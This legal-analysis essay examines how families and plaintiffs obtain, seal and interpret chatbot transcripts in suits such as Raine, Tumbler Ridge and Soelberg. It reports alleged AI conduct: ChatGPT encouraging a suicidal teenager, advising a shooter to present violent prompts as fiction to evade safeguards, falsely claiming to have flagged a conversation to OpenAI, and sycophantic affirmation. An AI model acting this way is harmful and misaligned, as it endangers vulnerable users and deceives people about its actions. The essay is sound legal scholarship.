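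OpenAI's terms of service help the estate a little because they have long given the user ownership of both the prompts and the replies, but ownership does not oblige OpenAI to supply a copy. Under the model law, the company may also ask for a court finding that the estate needs the material, and it need not hand over anything the user deleted. It has 60 days to comply with a valid request, twice as long as OpenAI ordinarily takes to erase a deleted chat.

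An executor has these rights only over the dead person's own account. First County Bank is the executor for Suzanne Adams, but the conversations in her case were in the account of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, and his estate had a much better claim to it. The bank alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to provide the full history. The bank's lawyers relied heavily on videos Soelberg had posted online, in which he scrolled through his chats. The videos show only what he chose to film, so they are a poor guide to what ChatGPT wrote about his mother in the last days of her life.

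### Keeping the record from disappearing

A family's lawyer usually starts by sending the company a preservation letter. American companies must keep relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and the letter makes it hard for them to deny that they expected one. A careful lawyer lists every email address the user may have registered with and asks the company to keep the whole server record. The letter does not oblige the company to show the family any of these records.

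Under Rule 37(e), if a party loses electronic evidence because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, a federal judge can order measures to cure the harm to the other side. The judge can tell jurors to assume that the evidence was unfavourable, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. OpenAI would probably face no penalty for erasing a chat on its ordinary schedule before anyone had complained.

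Under the Stored Communications Act, an American law enforcement agency can require a covered provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, without a court order. The Act's definition of a "governmental entity" includes only federal, state and local bodies in the United States, so the Lebanese police who examined Mathias Habib's devices could not have used this power directly.

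Canadian police have a similar power. In *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, explains that an officer with reasonable grounds to suspect an offence can demand that a company preserve data, and can then ask a judge to order the company to produce it. Lee warns that complications can slow the police down when the company is abroad.

Some families want to read the conversations before deciding whether to sue. California allows limited discovery before a lawsuit to preserve evidence, but the statute forbids using it to find out whether a claim exists. The family therefore has to write its complaint from whatever is on the user's phone and wait for the company's server records.

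### Discovery, and who may read the results

Once discovery opens, a plaintiff can send the company a written request for the user's records. The company ordinarily has 30 days to respond and may object that the request is irrelevant, too burdensome or an invasion of privacy. If the lawyers cannot agree, the judge decides. To avoid arguing over every document, the parties usually agree on a protective order, which lets each side mark material as confidential and limits the use of that material to the lawsuit. Many such orders have a stricter level, "attorneys' eyes only", for documents that lawyers may not show their clients.

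In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her written statement to a Senate subcommittee that September, Garcia said that her lawyers had reviewed some of the statements her son made in the minutes before his death and had referred to them in a court filing. She had not been allowed to see them herself because, she testified, Character Technologies claimed that they were its confidential "trade secrets". She asked Congress to stop companies from using that claim to withhold children's data from their parents.

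A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The hidden instructions behind a character and the model's settings might qualify. The messages a 14-year-old typed seem unlikely to, since they contain no engineering, and the replies had already appeared on his screen. The company might have argued that the full record would reveal how its system works, but it could have addressed that concern by removing the technical data and leaving the words. Public reports mention no ruling on this question before the case settled.

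A woman suing as Jane Doe obtained a transcript much faster, in a case where the user is still alive. She alleges that ChatGPT fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he used it to stalk and threaten her. Her *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), filed on 10 April, requested a temporary restraining order, a short-term emergency order, to keep him off ChatGPT. It also requested that OpenAI preserve and produce his complete chat logs and account records.

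Judge Harold Kahn of San Francisco Superior Court heard the application on 13 April. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026), he ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's legal team by 17 April. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. Doe disputes that, alleging she had already sent the company a notice of abuse.

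Four days is very quick for a document production. Kahn was responding to an alleged immediate danger, so his order is weak precedent for a family seeking records after a death. It does show that a California judge was willing to give one person's private conversations to someone else's lawyers before trial. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), OpenAI had pointed out that the order might affect the man's right to free speech, but the judge apparently did not discuss this. The blog's account comes from a research assistant who followed the hearing.

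Companies can also request private material from families. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended their son Adam's memorial, along with videos, photographs and the eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment".

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to look for other witnesses. A friend at the memorial might know about troubles that Adam never mentioned to ChatGPT, and his relationship with his parents is at issue because they are seeking damages for its loss. Eulogies are poor evidence of his troubles or of that relationship, since people rarely speak frankly about family conflict at a funeral. California judges weigh the seriousness of an intrusion against the other side's need for the material, so a request for the names of Adam's close friends would have been easier to defend than one for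 everybody who mourned him.

### Millions of other users' chats

The largest dispute over ChatGPT records arose in a New York copyright case in which The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI. They wanted ordinary users' conversations to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting relevant logs. In *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company on 13 May to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to erase. OpenAI said the order affected its Free, Plus, Pro and Teams customers but not its Enterprise or Edu ones.

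OpenAI objected that keeping everything was disproportionate to the needs of the case. Wang refused to reconsider, and on 26 June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned that some users might want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Wang also refused to let individual users join the case to object. One had warned of a "nationwide mass surveillance program", and *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* quotes her reply that the judiciary "is not a law enforcement agency".

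Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. In December 2025 OpenAI told the court that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal district court had ever ordered. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

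The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the news organisations asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it "chose obstruction" over releasing datasets and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also accuse it of deleting conversations (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*).

These rulings do not bind the judges in California, but they could help the families there. A sample of other users' conversations could show whether a reply was typical, and OpenAI can no longer argue that no court would order one. The families would need a different sample, of conversations about suicide or delusions. Removing names from such chats would protect users less, because people in distress tend to describe their lives in detail.

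### The Stored Communications Act argument

OpenAI has a further objection that does not depend on weighing privacy against need. If the Stored Communications Act applies, a provider may not disclose the contents of a user's communications at all unless an exception covers the disclosure. Applied to a chatbot, the argument has four premises:

1. ChatGPT is a kind of service that the Act covers.
2. A saved conversation is a kind of content that the Act protects.
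3. No exception allows the disclosure.
4. The Act governs the step in dispute, whether that is handing over the text or filing it in public.

Congress wrote the Act in 1986 to cover two kinds of business. An "electronic communication service" lets users send or receive electronic communications, such as emails and text messages. A "remote computing service" provides computer storage or processing to the public.

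In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), the federal court in northern California refused to treat Amazon as an electronic communication service merely because customers sent it information electronically. On the same reasoning, OpenAI would not be one merely because ChatGPT users send it text, since it is at one end of the communication and does not carry it between other people. ChatGPT's group chats could be treated differently, because several people use them to write to one another.

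Remote computing describes ChatGPT better, because the model processes what the user sends and the company stores the result. But the Act protects this content only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it and has no authority to access it for other purposes. OpenAI trains its models on consumer chats unless the user opts out, which weakens the claim that it only stores and processes them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action in which two users allege that outside contractors read millions of conversations without consent. If true, this weakens the claim further.

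A California appeal court accepted a similar point in *Snap v. Superior Court* (2024), holding that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act's restrictions because they used customers' content for their own business. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review the decision, so it is not a secure precedent. Its reasoning is also awkward for chatbots, because the Act could protect a business account that OpenAI does not use for training but would not protect a teenager's free account.

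Even a covered provider may disclose a message to its intended recipient, or with the consent of the sender or the intended recipient. OpenAI can therefore itself consent to disclosure if the user was writing to OpenAI, which makes the company the recipient, but not if it only carried the message.

In a November 2025 letter in the New York case, OpenAI compared itself to a carrier, arguing that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under a protective order. The comparison is fair on privacy, since people put equally personal things in Gmail and ChatGPT. But the stronger view seems to be that OpenAI is a party to the conversation, because it runs the system that processes each message and generates the reply, while Google does not write the answers to its customers' emails. One could object that ChatGPT users are writing to a program and expect no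 employee to read their messages, so OpenAI is no more a recipient than the maker of a word processor is. Many users probably do see it that way, but the law has no way to treat the program as a separate recipient.

The Act also lets a provider disclose content when necessary to protect its own rights or property, which might allow OpenAI to use a transcript in its defence. A provider may alert a governmental entity in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. No exception mentions civil lawsuits, and courts have generally refused to let a subpoena override the Act. However, California courts have compelled providers to comply when the user consents.

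A dead user's estate may be able to consent to disclosure on the user's behalf. In *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a dead man's personal representatives could consent to the release of his emails. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow that decision, but if they do, the Stored Communications Act should not be an obstacle for families like the Raines, who are suing in their son's place.

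The objection is more serious when the plaintiffs are the user's victims. Adams's estate cannot consent for Soelberg, although his own estate could. Doe's former boyfriend is alive and can refuse. The families in Tumbler Ridge have no authority to consent for the person who shot their children. To overcome the objection, these plaintiffs have to show that the Act does not cover ChatGPT, or that OpenAI can consent for itself.

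### Judge Corley's ruling in the Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI raised the Act in the Tumbler Ridge suits to try to keep the shooter's conversations off the public docket. The plaintiffs, who by then included the province of British Columbia, had quoted the conversations in amended complaints and in briefs opposing OpenAI's separate motion to send the suits to Canadian courts (described in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). The province had also attached the complete logs to its complaint as Exhibit 1.

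Federal courts presume that the public may read what judges read. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions to Seal*, from an unrelated dispute between X Corp. and the data company Bright Data, sets out the test used in that district. A party needs "compelling reasons" to seal a filing that is more than tangentially related to the merits of a case, as a complaint plainly is. The court also applied the test in a copyright suit against an AI company, in *Order on Sealing Motions in Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC* (2026). Neither vague claims of possible harm nor a protective order covering the document is enough to justify sealing. A family's lawyer who receives a transcript in confidence may therefore still be able to put it on the public record later.

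OpenAI and its co-defendant Sam Altman gave three grounds, but Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled on 3 December 2026 that they had not met this standard.

They relied on the continuing criminal investigation by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Corley answered that neither the RCMP nor any part of the provincial government had asked her to seal anything. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that the province opposed sealing. Police sometimes need secrecy, for example to avoid influencing witnesses, but they can ask for it themselves. OpenAI could not tell the judge which passages would harm the investigation.

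Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) adds that OpenAI had also not shown that it could not consent to the disclosure, which depends on whether it was a party to the conversation. Faisal's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026) reports that Corley found the same failure for the shooter's second account.

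Corley found that OpenAI had not carried its burden, but did not rule out that the Act could cover a chatbot. OpenAI could make the argument again with a fuller explanation of how ChatGPT stores and uses conversations. The Act was also a poor basis for opposing this request, because it restricts what a provider may disclose, and the plaintiffs, who are not providers, already had the text. The objection would be stronger earlier in a case, when a plaintiff first asks OpenAI for someone else's chats.

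Corley dismissed the remaining ground, British Columbia's privacy law, as a "vague reference". She noted that the sealing motions had been pending for more than a month and that no one in the province had come forward to assert a privacy interest. She also called a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" because the media had already published many of the conversations. The magazine Mother Jones had run two articles about them that autumn.

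Corley allowed two kinds of redaction, both of which the plaintiffs had asked for. One covers tactical and operational guidance for making explosives or other weapons. The other covers references to third parties, whom the plaintiffs described as living people. She found one third party's name in the complaint from the British Columbia government bodies.

She refused a redaction for "potential minor sexual content" that the plaintiffs had also wanted. She wrote that a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems, including its alleged responses to requests for violent sexual fantasies. A passage is harder to redact when it bears closely on what the company is accused of, even if the plaintiffs also want it redacted.

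The order was narrower than news reports of it, which tended to announce the release of the conversations. Corley told the plaintiffs to publicly file the amended complaints and briefs, with the permitted redactions, on 8 December. Exhibit 1 stayed sealed for now. According to Bot Mutiny, the parties had seven days to discuss what to redact from the complete logs and 14 days to file a single motion covering everything they still wanted to seal. Those periods would end on 10 and 17 December. Faisal gives the same periods, but The Canadian Press reports that the parties were to meet within 14 days. Corley also denied as moot a request by Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, to intervene and have the records unsealed.

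The ruling does not bind Judge Schulman in the San Francisco coordinated cases, but California's sealing rules are at least as demanding. A judge must find an overriding interest that would probably be harmed without sealing, and must seal no more than necessary. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had filed Adam Raine's transcripts under seal and limited what it quoted from them in public. If someone challenges the sealing, the company will need reasons specific to those conversations.

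A state court in Georgia reached a similar result in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit by a radio host about whom ChatGPT had made false statements. In its *Order Unsealing Records* (2025), the court unsealed parts of the file at the request of a law school clinic, finding that nobody had shown a privacy harm that clearly outweighed the public interest. Neither side had opposed the request.

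### Whose privacy is at stake

The person with the most to lose from publication is often dead, and American law does little to protect the privacy of the dead, since a claim for invasion of privacy generally ends when the person dies. Relatives have some rights of their own. In *National Archives v. Favish* (2004), the Supreme Court accepted that a family had a privacy interest in photographs of a relative's death scene. A family could argue that it has a similar interest in a child's last conversation.

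In most of the suicide cases, the family wants the transcripts made public and the company wants them kept secret. Parents have good reasons to publish, including warning other parents. But a teenager may have told a chatbot about his sexuality, or about his anger at his parents, because he did not want them to know. The model law on digital assets protects the contents of communications for this reason, unless the user agreed to share them. In court, nobody represents the teenager's interest in privacy. His parents bring the survival claim in his place, and a company that argues for his privacy is also protecting itself from embarrassment. A judge could appoint a neutral lawyer to read the transcript and propose redactions, which would cost little compared with the rest of the litigation.

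People named in a conversation are in a weaker position because they may not know it exists. A user in crisis might write about a friend's drug use or a sister's abortion. Redacting living people's names, as was done in the Tumbler Ridge filings, is a sensible minimum. It will not always be enough, because in a town of a few thousand people a description can identify someone as easily as a name.

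Retaining and disclosing transcripts also affects chatbot users who have nothing to do with these suits. During the New York case, the National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV) warned that survivors of abuse use ChatGPT to look for legal help or plan for their safety, and argued that keeping chats they had deleted put them at risk of exposure. Doe had the opposite need, since she wanted the chats of a man she says was stalking her. A rule that made every conversation easy to obtain would help women in her position, but it would also help abusers who sue their former partners. Judges can separate the two only by looking at who is asking and for what, which favours narrow orders about one account over orders to retain everyone's chats.

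Lee reads the Tumbler Ridge ruling too broadly in concluding that users cannot claim the same privacy interest in what they type to a chatbot because it becomes a record held by a company. Corley was ruling on a dead user's conversations, which the press had already published, and the company gave weak reasons for keeping them secret. A living user who objected in person would have a stronger case. Lee also sees a strong argument that the Canadian constitution protects chatbot conversations from unreasonable searches, though no Canadian appeal court appears to have decided the question.

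The public, however, has an interest in knowing what a product used by hundreds of millions of people wrote to someone before a killing or a suicide. A redacted transcript can meet some of that interest. Readers could copy instructions for violence or self-harm, and they don't need to see those instructions to understand that a chatbot gave them. Corley's redaction for weapons would be easy to apply to methods of suicide.

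One drawback of partial publication is that the plaintiffs choose what to quote. On 7 December, four days after the ruling, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits and accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The public could test that accusation against the complete logs in Exhibit 1, which OpenAI had asked the judge to keep sealed.

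## How the two sides read the same conversation

No jury will read ten thousand messages, so lawyers have to reduce a long transcript to something they can argue from. Any defendant can therefore accuse the plaintiffs of quoting selectively, as OpenAI did in the Tumbler Ridge suits. Lawyers can treat one exchange as decisive, count messages of a certain kind, or chart how the conversation changed over months. Plaintiffs have tended to lead with an exchange and companies with a count, but the Raines use all three methods.

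### The decisive exchange

Matthew and Maria Raine build much of their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) around a few exchanges from their son Adam's last weeks. They allege that five days before he died, Adam told ChatGPT that he did not want his parents to think they had done something wrong, and that ChatGPT replied that this did not mean he owed them survival. They also allege that Adam wrote of leaving something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out.

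If the server record confirms these lines, they prove that ChatGPT sent them to a suicidal 16-year-old, and a jury needs no expert to see what is wrong with them. Good replies elsewhere, however many, would not change that. The lines don't prove how often ChatGPT wrote this way, and whether they led to Adam's death is a separate question of causation.

Short quotations can also mislead, even within one document. The summary at the front of the Raines' complaint quotes ChatGPT's answer to a question Adam asked about his plan a few hours before he died. The quoted sentence ends there with a full stop, but in the longer extract later in the complaint it continues with a qualification. Although the qualification hardly makes the answer safe, and trimming a quotation for a summary is ordinary advocacy, a defence lawyer could use the difference to argue that the complaint quotes selectively.

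The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also rely on particular exchanges. Mark Stacey's wife, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, was an educational assistant who died in the attack. In his amended complaint, he alleges that the shooter repeatedly prompted ChatGPT to write stories in which the shooter committed gun violence (The Canadian Press, *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) adds the allegations that ChatGPT advised the shooter to present violent prompts as fiction to avoid its safeguards, and that its last message came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing". *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents* (Owen, 2026) begins with ChatGPT's advice to the shooter on that day.

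ChatGPT ordinarily writes conversation titles itself, from the opening messages, so this title may not be the shooter's own statement of her plan, though it reads like one. If ChatGPT wrote it, the title is weaker evidence of her intentions and stronger evidence that OpenAI's software had identified the subject. The stories are harder to interpret, because a violent story may be a rehearsal or only a story. To tell which, a reader has to look at the surrounding messages, and perhaps at messages from weeks before.

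### Rule 106 and the rest of the conversation

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require it to introduce at the same time any other part, or any related statement, that the jury should in fairness consider with it. Without this rule, jurors might hear only a misleading excerpt for weeks before the defence opened its case.

Since a 2023 amendment to the federal rule, a party can complete an excerpt even with hearsay. This helps families, who otherwise need a hearsay exception to offer the user's messages as true. Suppose a company reads out a user's message about an old suicide attempt. If the user went on to write that he had been well for the two years since, the estate could insist that the jury hear that too. Section 356 of California's Evidence Code, which governs Raine, works in much the same way.

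Under either rule, a party can add only the parts of the transcript that explain or correct the part already in evidence. The rest of the same reply would usually qualify, and so would the message it answered. A referral to a crisis line three months earlier probably would not, because it shows only that ChatGPT gave a better response on another day. OpenAI could still offer that referral as evidence in its own case.

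Rule 106 applies to evidence, so OpenAI cannot use it against quotations in a complaint. It can instead rely on incorporation by reference, which allows a federal judge to consider the whole of a document that a complaint quotes extensively. British Columbia attached the complete logs to its own complaint, so Judge Corley can already compare them with the quotations. But she cannot use them to choose OpenAI's reading over a reasonable reading by the plaintiffs. The Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) against settling factual disputes this way at the start of a case. According to EconoTimes, the hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss is on 11 February 2027.

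### Counting messages

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI's published count in Raine comes from a court filing of 25 November 2025. The Raines' figures are in their amended complaint. An automated classifier sets a moderation flag when a message appears to concern self-harm, violence or another listed risk.

| What the party counted | Given by | Number |
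|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | Raines | 213 |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | Raines | 1,275 |
| Messages with a moderation flag for self-harm | Raines | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50 per cent | Raines | 181 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 90 per cent | Raines | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | Raines | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | Raines | More than 20 |
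| Times ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help | OpenAI | More than 100 |

The Raines stress that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. But chatbots tend to write more than their users, and their referrals to help in the United States usually name the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which adds a mention each time. The Raines' total therefore probably includes some of the replies that OpenAI counts in its favour. A more useful count would separate replies that warned Adam from replies that encouraged him, which a word search cannot do.

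The source of the moderation scores is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported the main totals, including the 377 flagged messages, the day after the Raines first sued, before they could have had discovery. A user's data export doesn't normally include moderation scores. The Raines allege that OpenAI's systems recorded the data in real time, but their lawyers may have run Adam's messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers. If so, the scores show how that tool rates the messages, and only OpenAI's server records can show what its systems registered while Adam was alive. Whether those records would prove what the company knew is a separate question.

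Of the 377 flagged messages, 196 scored 50 per cent or less. OpenAI could call those doubtful, and the Raines could answer that 181 higher scores for one teenager were plenty. Both sides also have to deal with the last photograph Adam uploaded, hours before his death. The Raines allege that it showed his preparations and that the moderation tool gave it a self-harm score of 0 per cent, so a count of flagged messages would miss it.

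OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help is also hard to interpret without a denominator. If each referral answered a different one of Adam's 213 mentions of suicide, ChatGPT directed him to help about half the time, but the share was lower if several referrals answered the same mention. According to Fortune's summary, the Raines allege that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, which is compatible with OpenAI's count. The company argues that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, but the public cannot check this while the transcripts are under seal.

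In the Tumbler Ridge suits, OpenAI has told the court that ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These totals may overlap, because one reply can do both. OpenAI also cites more than 10,000 messages that do not refer to the school or to any plaintiff. That may affect whether it had a duty to protect particular people, but a user can plan an attack without naming the place. If the 10,000 messages are the whole transcript and half of them are ChatGPT's, the chatbot refused a little over a third of the time. Many of its other replies were no doubt harmless.

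Bot Mutiny cites a remark by the news site TechCrunch that this defence does not necessarily deny the chatbot's alleged conduct. That is right, since the plaintiffs can accept that all 1,800 refusals occurred and still prove every exchange they quote.

In Gavalas, Google replied that Gemini repeatedly referred Jonathan to a crisis line, but it did not say how many times. Even an exact number would not show what Gemini wrote after each referral. If Gemini went back to playing his wife, Jonathan might have taken the referral as an interruption by the company and the wife as real. Google has a much better argument if Gemini dropped the role and did not resume it.

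A chatbot can refuse most of a user's dangerous requests and still fail in a way that proves fatal. Suppose a user sends 500 dangerous requests and the chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of answering each one. On average, it will refuse 495 and answer five. The chance that it refuses all 500 is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Both sides can then describe the same transcript truthfully to the jury, the company by citing the nearly 500 refusals and the family by reading out the five answers.

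Real users also rephrase and try again. Suppose the 500 requests are 25 questions, each asked in 20 ways. The chance of getting at least one dangerous answer to a given question is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent, so the user would get dangerous answers to four or five of the 25. The failure rate is 1 per cent if an expert counts requests and 18 per cent if the expert counts questions. Retrying also adds refusals, so a very large number of them may partly reflect how determined the user was.

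The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent. If ChatGPT did advise the shooter to present her prompts as fiction, as the plaintiffs allege, later attempts were more likely to succeed than earlier ones. Refusals still help OpenAI when a jury decides whether the company was careless, because they are evidence that it built safeguards and that these often worked.

### Change over time

The Raines use the rise in flagged messages, from two or three a week to more than 20, to argue that Adam's decline was visible. They also allege that he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language increased tenfold. If both rose about tenfold, self-harm took up about the same share of the conversation as before. The rise in absolute numbers still supports the argument that OpenAI had more and more to notice, but it is weaker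 support for a claim that ChatGPT steered the conversation towards suicide.

The complaint gives weekly counts only for the start of December, when there were two or three flags a week, and for the week of Adam's death, when there were 20. A steady rise between the two would produce a little over 200 flags, well short of 377. Either some weeks had far more than 20 flags, which would suggest a sudden decline, or many of the flags date from before December, which would suggest a slow one. A chart of flags by week would show which happened.

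The Raines also connect the trend to a company decision, alleging that OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025 and that Adam's use soared afterwards. One user's history cannot establish that link, because a teenager in crisis might have turned to ChatGPT more that spring anyway. Evidence that other teenagers' conversations about suicide also grew longer after 12 February would be much more persuasive, but only OpenAI has the records that could show this.

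OpenAI's total of more than 100 referrals also doesn't show when they occurred. In a blog post published the day the Raines sued and quoted in their amended complaint, the company acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said, for example, that ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later offer an answer that goes against its safeguards. If that happened with Adam, most of the referrals would date from the early months. The Raines' lawyers could test this by dividing each week's referrals by that week's flagged messages.

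The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits claim that updates to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for the shooter to obtain violent content. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI replies that she received a series of "safe-completion" responses, which leave out dangerous material without refusing outright. OpenAI says she then wrote that she disliked the newer updates and would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90 per cent.

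This is a good answer to the claim about the updates, since people rarely stop using a product because it gives them more of what they want. It works poorly against the rest of the case because the remaining tenth of her use could include the conversation on the day of the attack, which matters most to the plaintiffs.

### Steven Adler's reading of the Brooks conversations

Lawyers on both sides choose what to count after they have read the transcript and know how it ended. A few outsiders have tried to read such conversations more systematically. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the conversations of Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe over three weeks of talking with ChatGPT that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. Adler published his analysis the month before the suits of November 2025, in which Brooks is one of the surviving plaintiffs.

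ChatGPT repeatedly told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI for reinforcing delusions and psychological distress, but Fortune (2025) reports that this was false. A lawyer with only the transcript might have offered those messages as proof that OpenAI knew about Brooks.

Adler also ran some of the conversations through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab to study users' emotional well-being and released publicly in March 2025. Futurism reports that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks and affirmation of his "uniqueness" in more than 90 per cent. According to the news report *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, Adler used a sample of 200 messages.

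A random sample of 200 would be large enough, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The lack of a comparison is a bigger problem. ChatGPT also agrees with people about recipes and spreadsheets, so without the same classifiers' results for ordinary users, nobody can tell how unusual 85 per cent is. A court would also want to know the classifiers' error rate. The tools appeal to Brooks's lawyers largely because they are OpenAI's own, which makes it awkward for the company to call them worthless.

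### Coding the transcripts of nineteen users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families reported it. The researchers believe it is the first in-depth study of transcripts from such cases. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model in many of the lawsuits.

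The researchers recruited volunteers through a survey, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and referrals from journalists. They left out transcripts with no apparent delusions, so the sample cannot show how common delusions are among chatbot users, or whether people who stayed well received similar replies. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is small and unrepresentative, and that they found correlations but did not establish causes.

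The team read transcripts and drew up a list of 28 codes for the messages, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. The team accepted scores of seven or more for most codes, but required nine for the codes about harm.

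The researchers checked the model against their own judgement on 560 messages, with three people rating each one. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that discounts agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the coders agreed no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. The model matched the human majority on 77.9 per cent of the messages. Chance alone would have produced about 49 per cent, so kappa was (0.779 − 0.491) / (1 − 0.491), or 0.566. Although the human coders all co-wrote the study and knew the codes well, agreement among them was only slightly higher, at 0.613, because people disagree about what counts as flattery or delusion.

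Some codes were also much less reliable than the averages indicate. For messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its own abilities, the model's agreement with the human majority was 0.08, little better than chance. Two researchers checked every message that the model had marked as expressing a user's suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages but only 82 of 133 violent ones, so the model's count of violent messages was more than 60 per cent higher than the confirmed count. They did not search the rest of the transcripts for messages the model had missed.

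The results resemble what both sides allege in court. In the three messages after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or gave a referral in 56.4 per cent of cases, which a company could use in its defence. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent, or about seven of 69 cases, which a family could use to support its complaint.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it in its next few messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after either one sent a romantic message. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because people already attached to a chatbot may both write romantic messages and stay longer.

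Some of the paper's figures conflict. Chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases according to the introduction and a chart caption in the results, but in 17 per cent according to the text of the results. The researchers may have swapped two numbers, since 16.7 per cent is also the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. The paper also puts sycophantic replies at more than 80 per cent in one place and more than 70 per cent in another. These conflicts don't ruin the study, but a cross-examiner could find them quickly.

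### What an expert witness would have to do

Under Rule 702, the party calling an expert must show that the expert more likely than not used reliable methods and applied them reliably. Judges commonly ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong. California judges must also exclude speculative expert opinion. Moore and colleagues have published their codes and error figures, which an expert could build on. However, they recommend their tool only for broad statistics or for finding messages that humans then check, and they do not suggest that it can distinguish a delusional transcript from an ordinary one.

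An expert in Raine would need the complete server record, including abandoned versions of replies, and would have to define each code before coding began. "Refusal" would need a careful definition because some replies open with an apology and then supply a milder version of what the user asked for. OpenAI's total of 1,800 in the Tumbler Ridge suits could change a good deal depending on how its lawyers classified such replies. The expert would also have to decide whether to count messages or questions, because the two counts can differ widely.

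At least two people should then code the messages independently, without knowing which side is paying. Ideally they would not know the outcome either, because a reader who knows that a boy died will see warnings in messages that might otherwise look like ordinary teenage gloom. They need more context than the three previous messages, since a user may have set up a fictional scene fifty messages earlier. The expert should report how often the coders agreed on each code, and check a sample of unmarked messages to estimate how many the coders missed. If an AI model does the first pass, the expert should disclose its version and instructions, run it more than once, and have people confirm every message the opinion relies on.

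To argue that the chatbot behaved abnormally, the expert would also have to code other users' conversations the same way, including those of distressed people who came to no harm. Families could get these conversations only from the company, through a court order like the one for 20 million chats in the New York copyright case.

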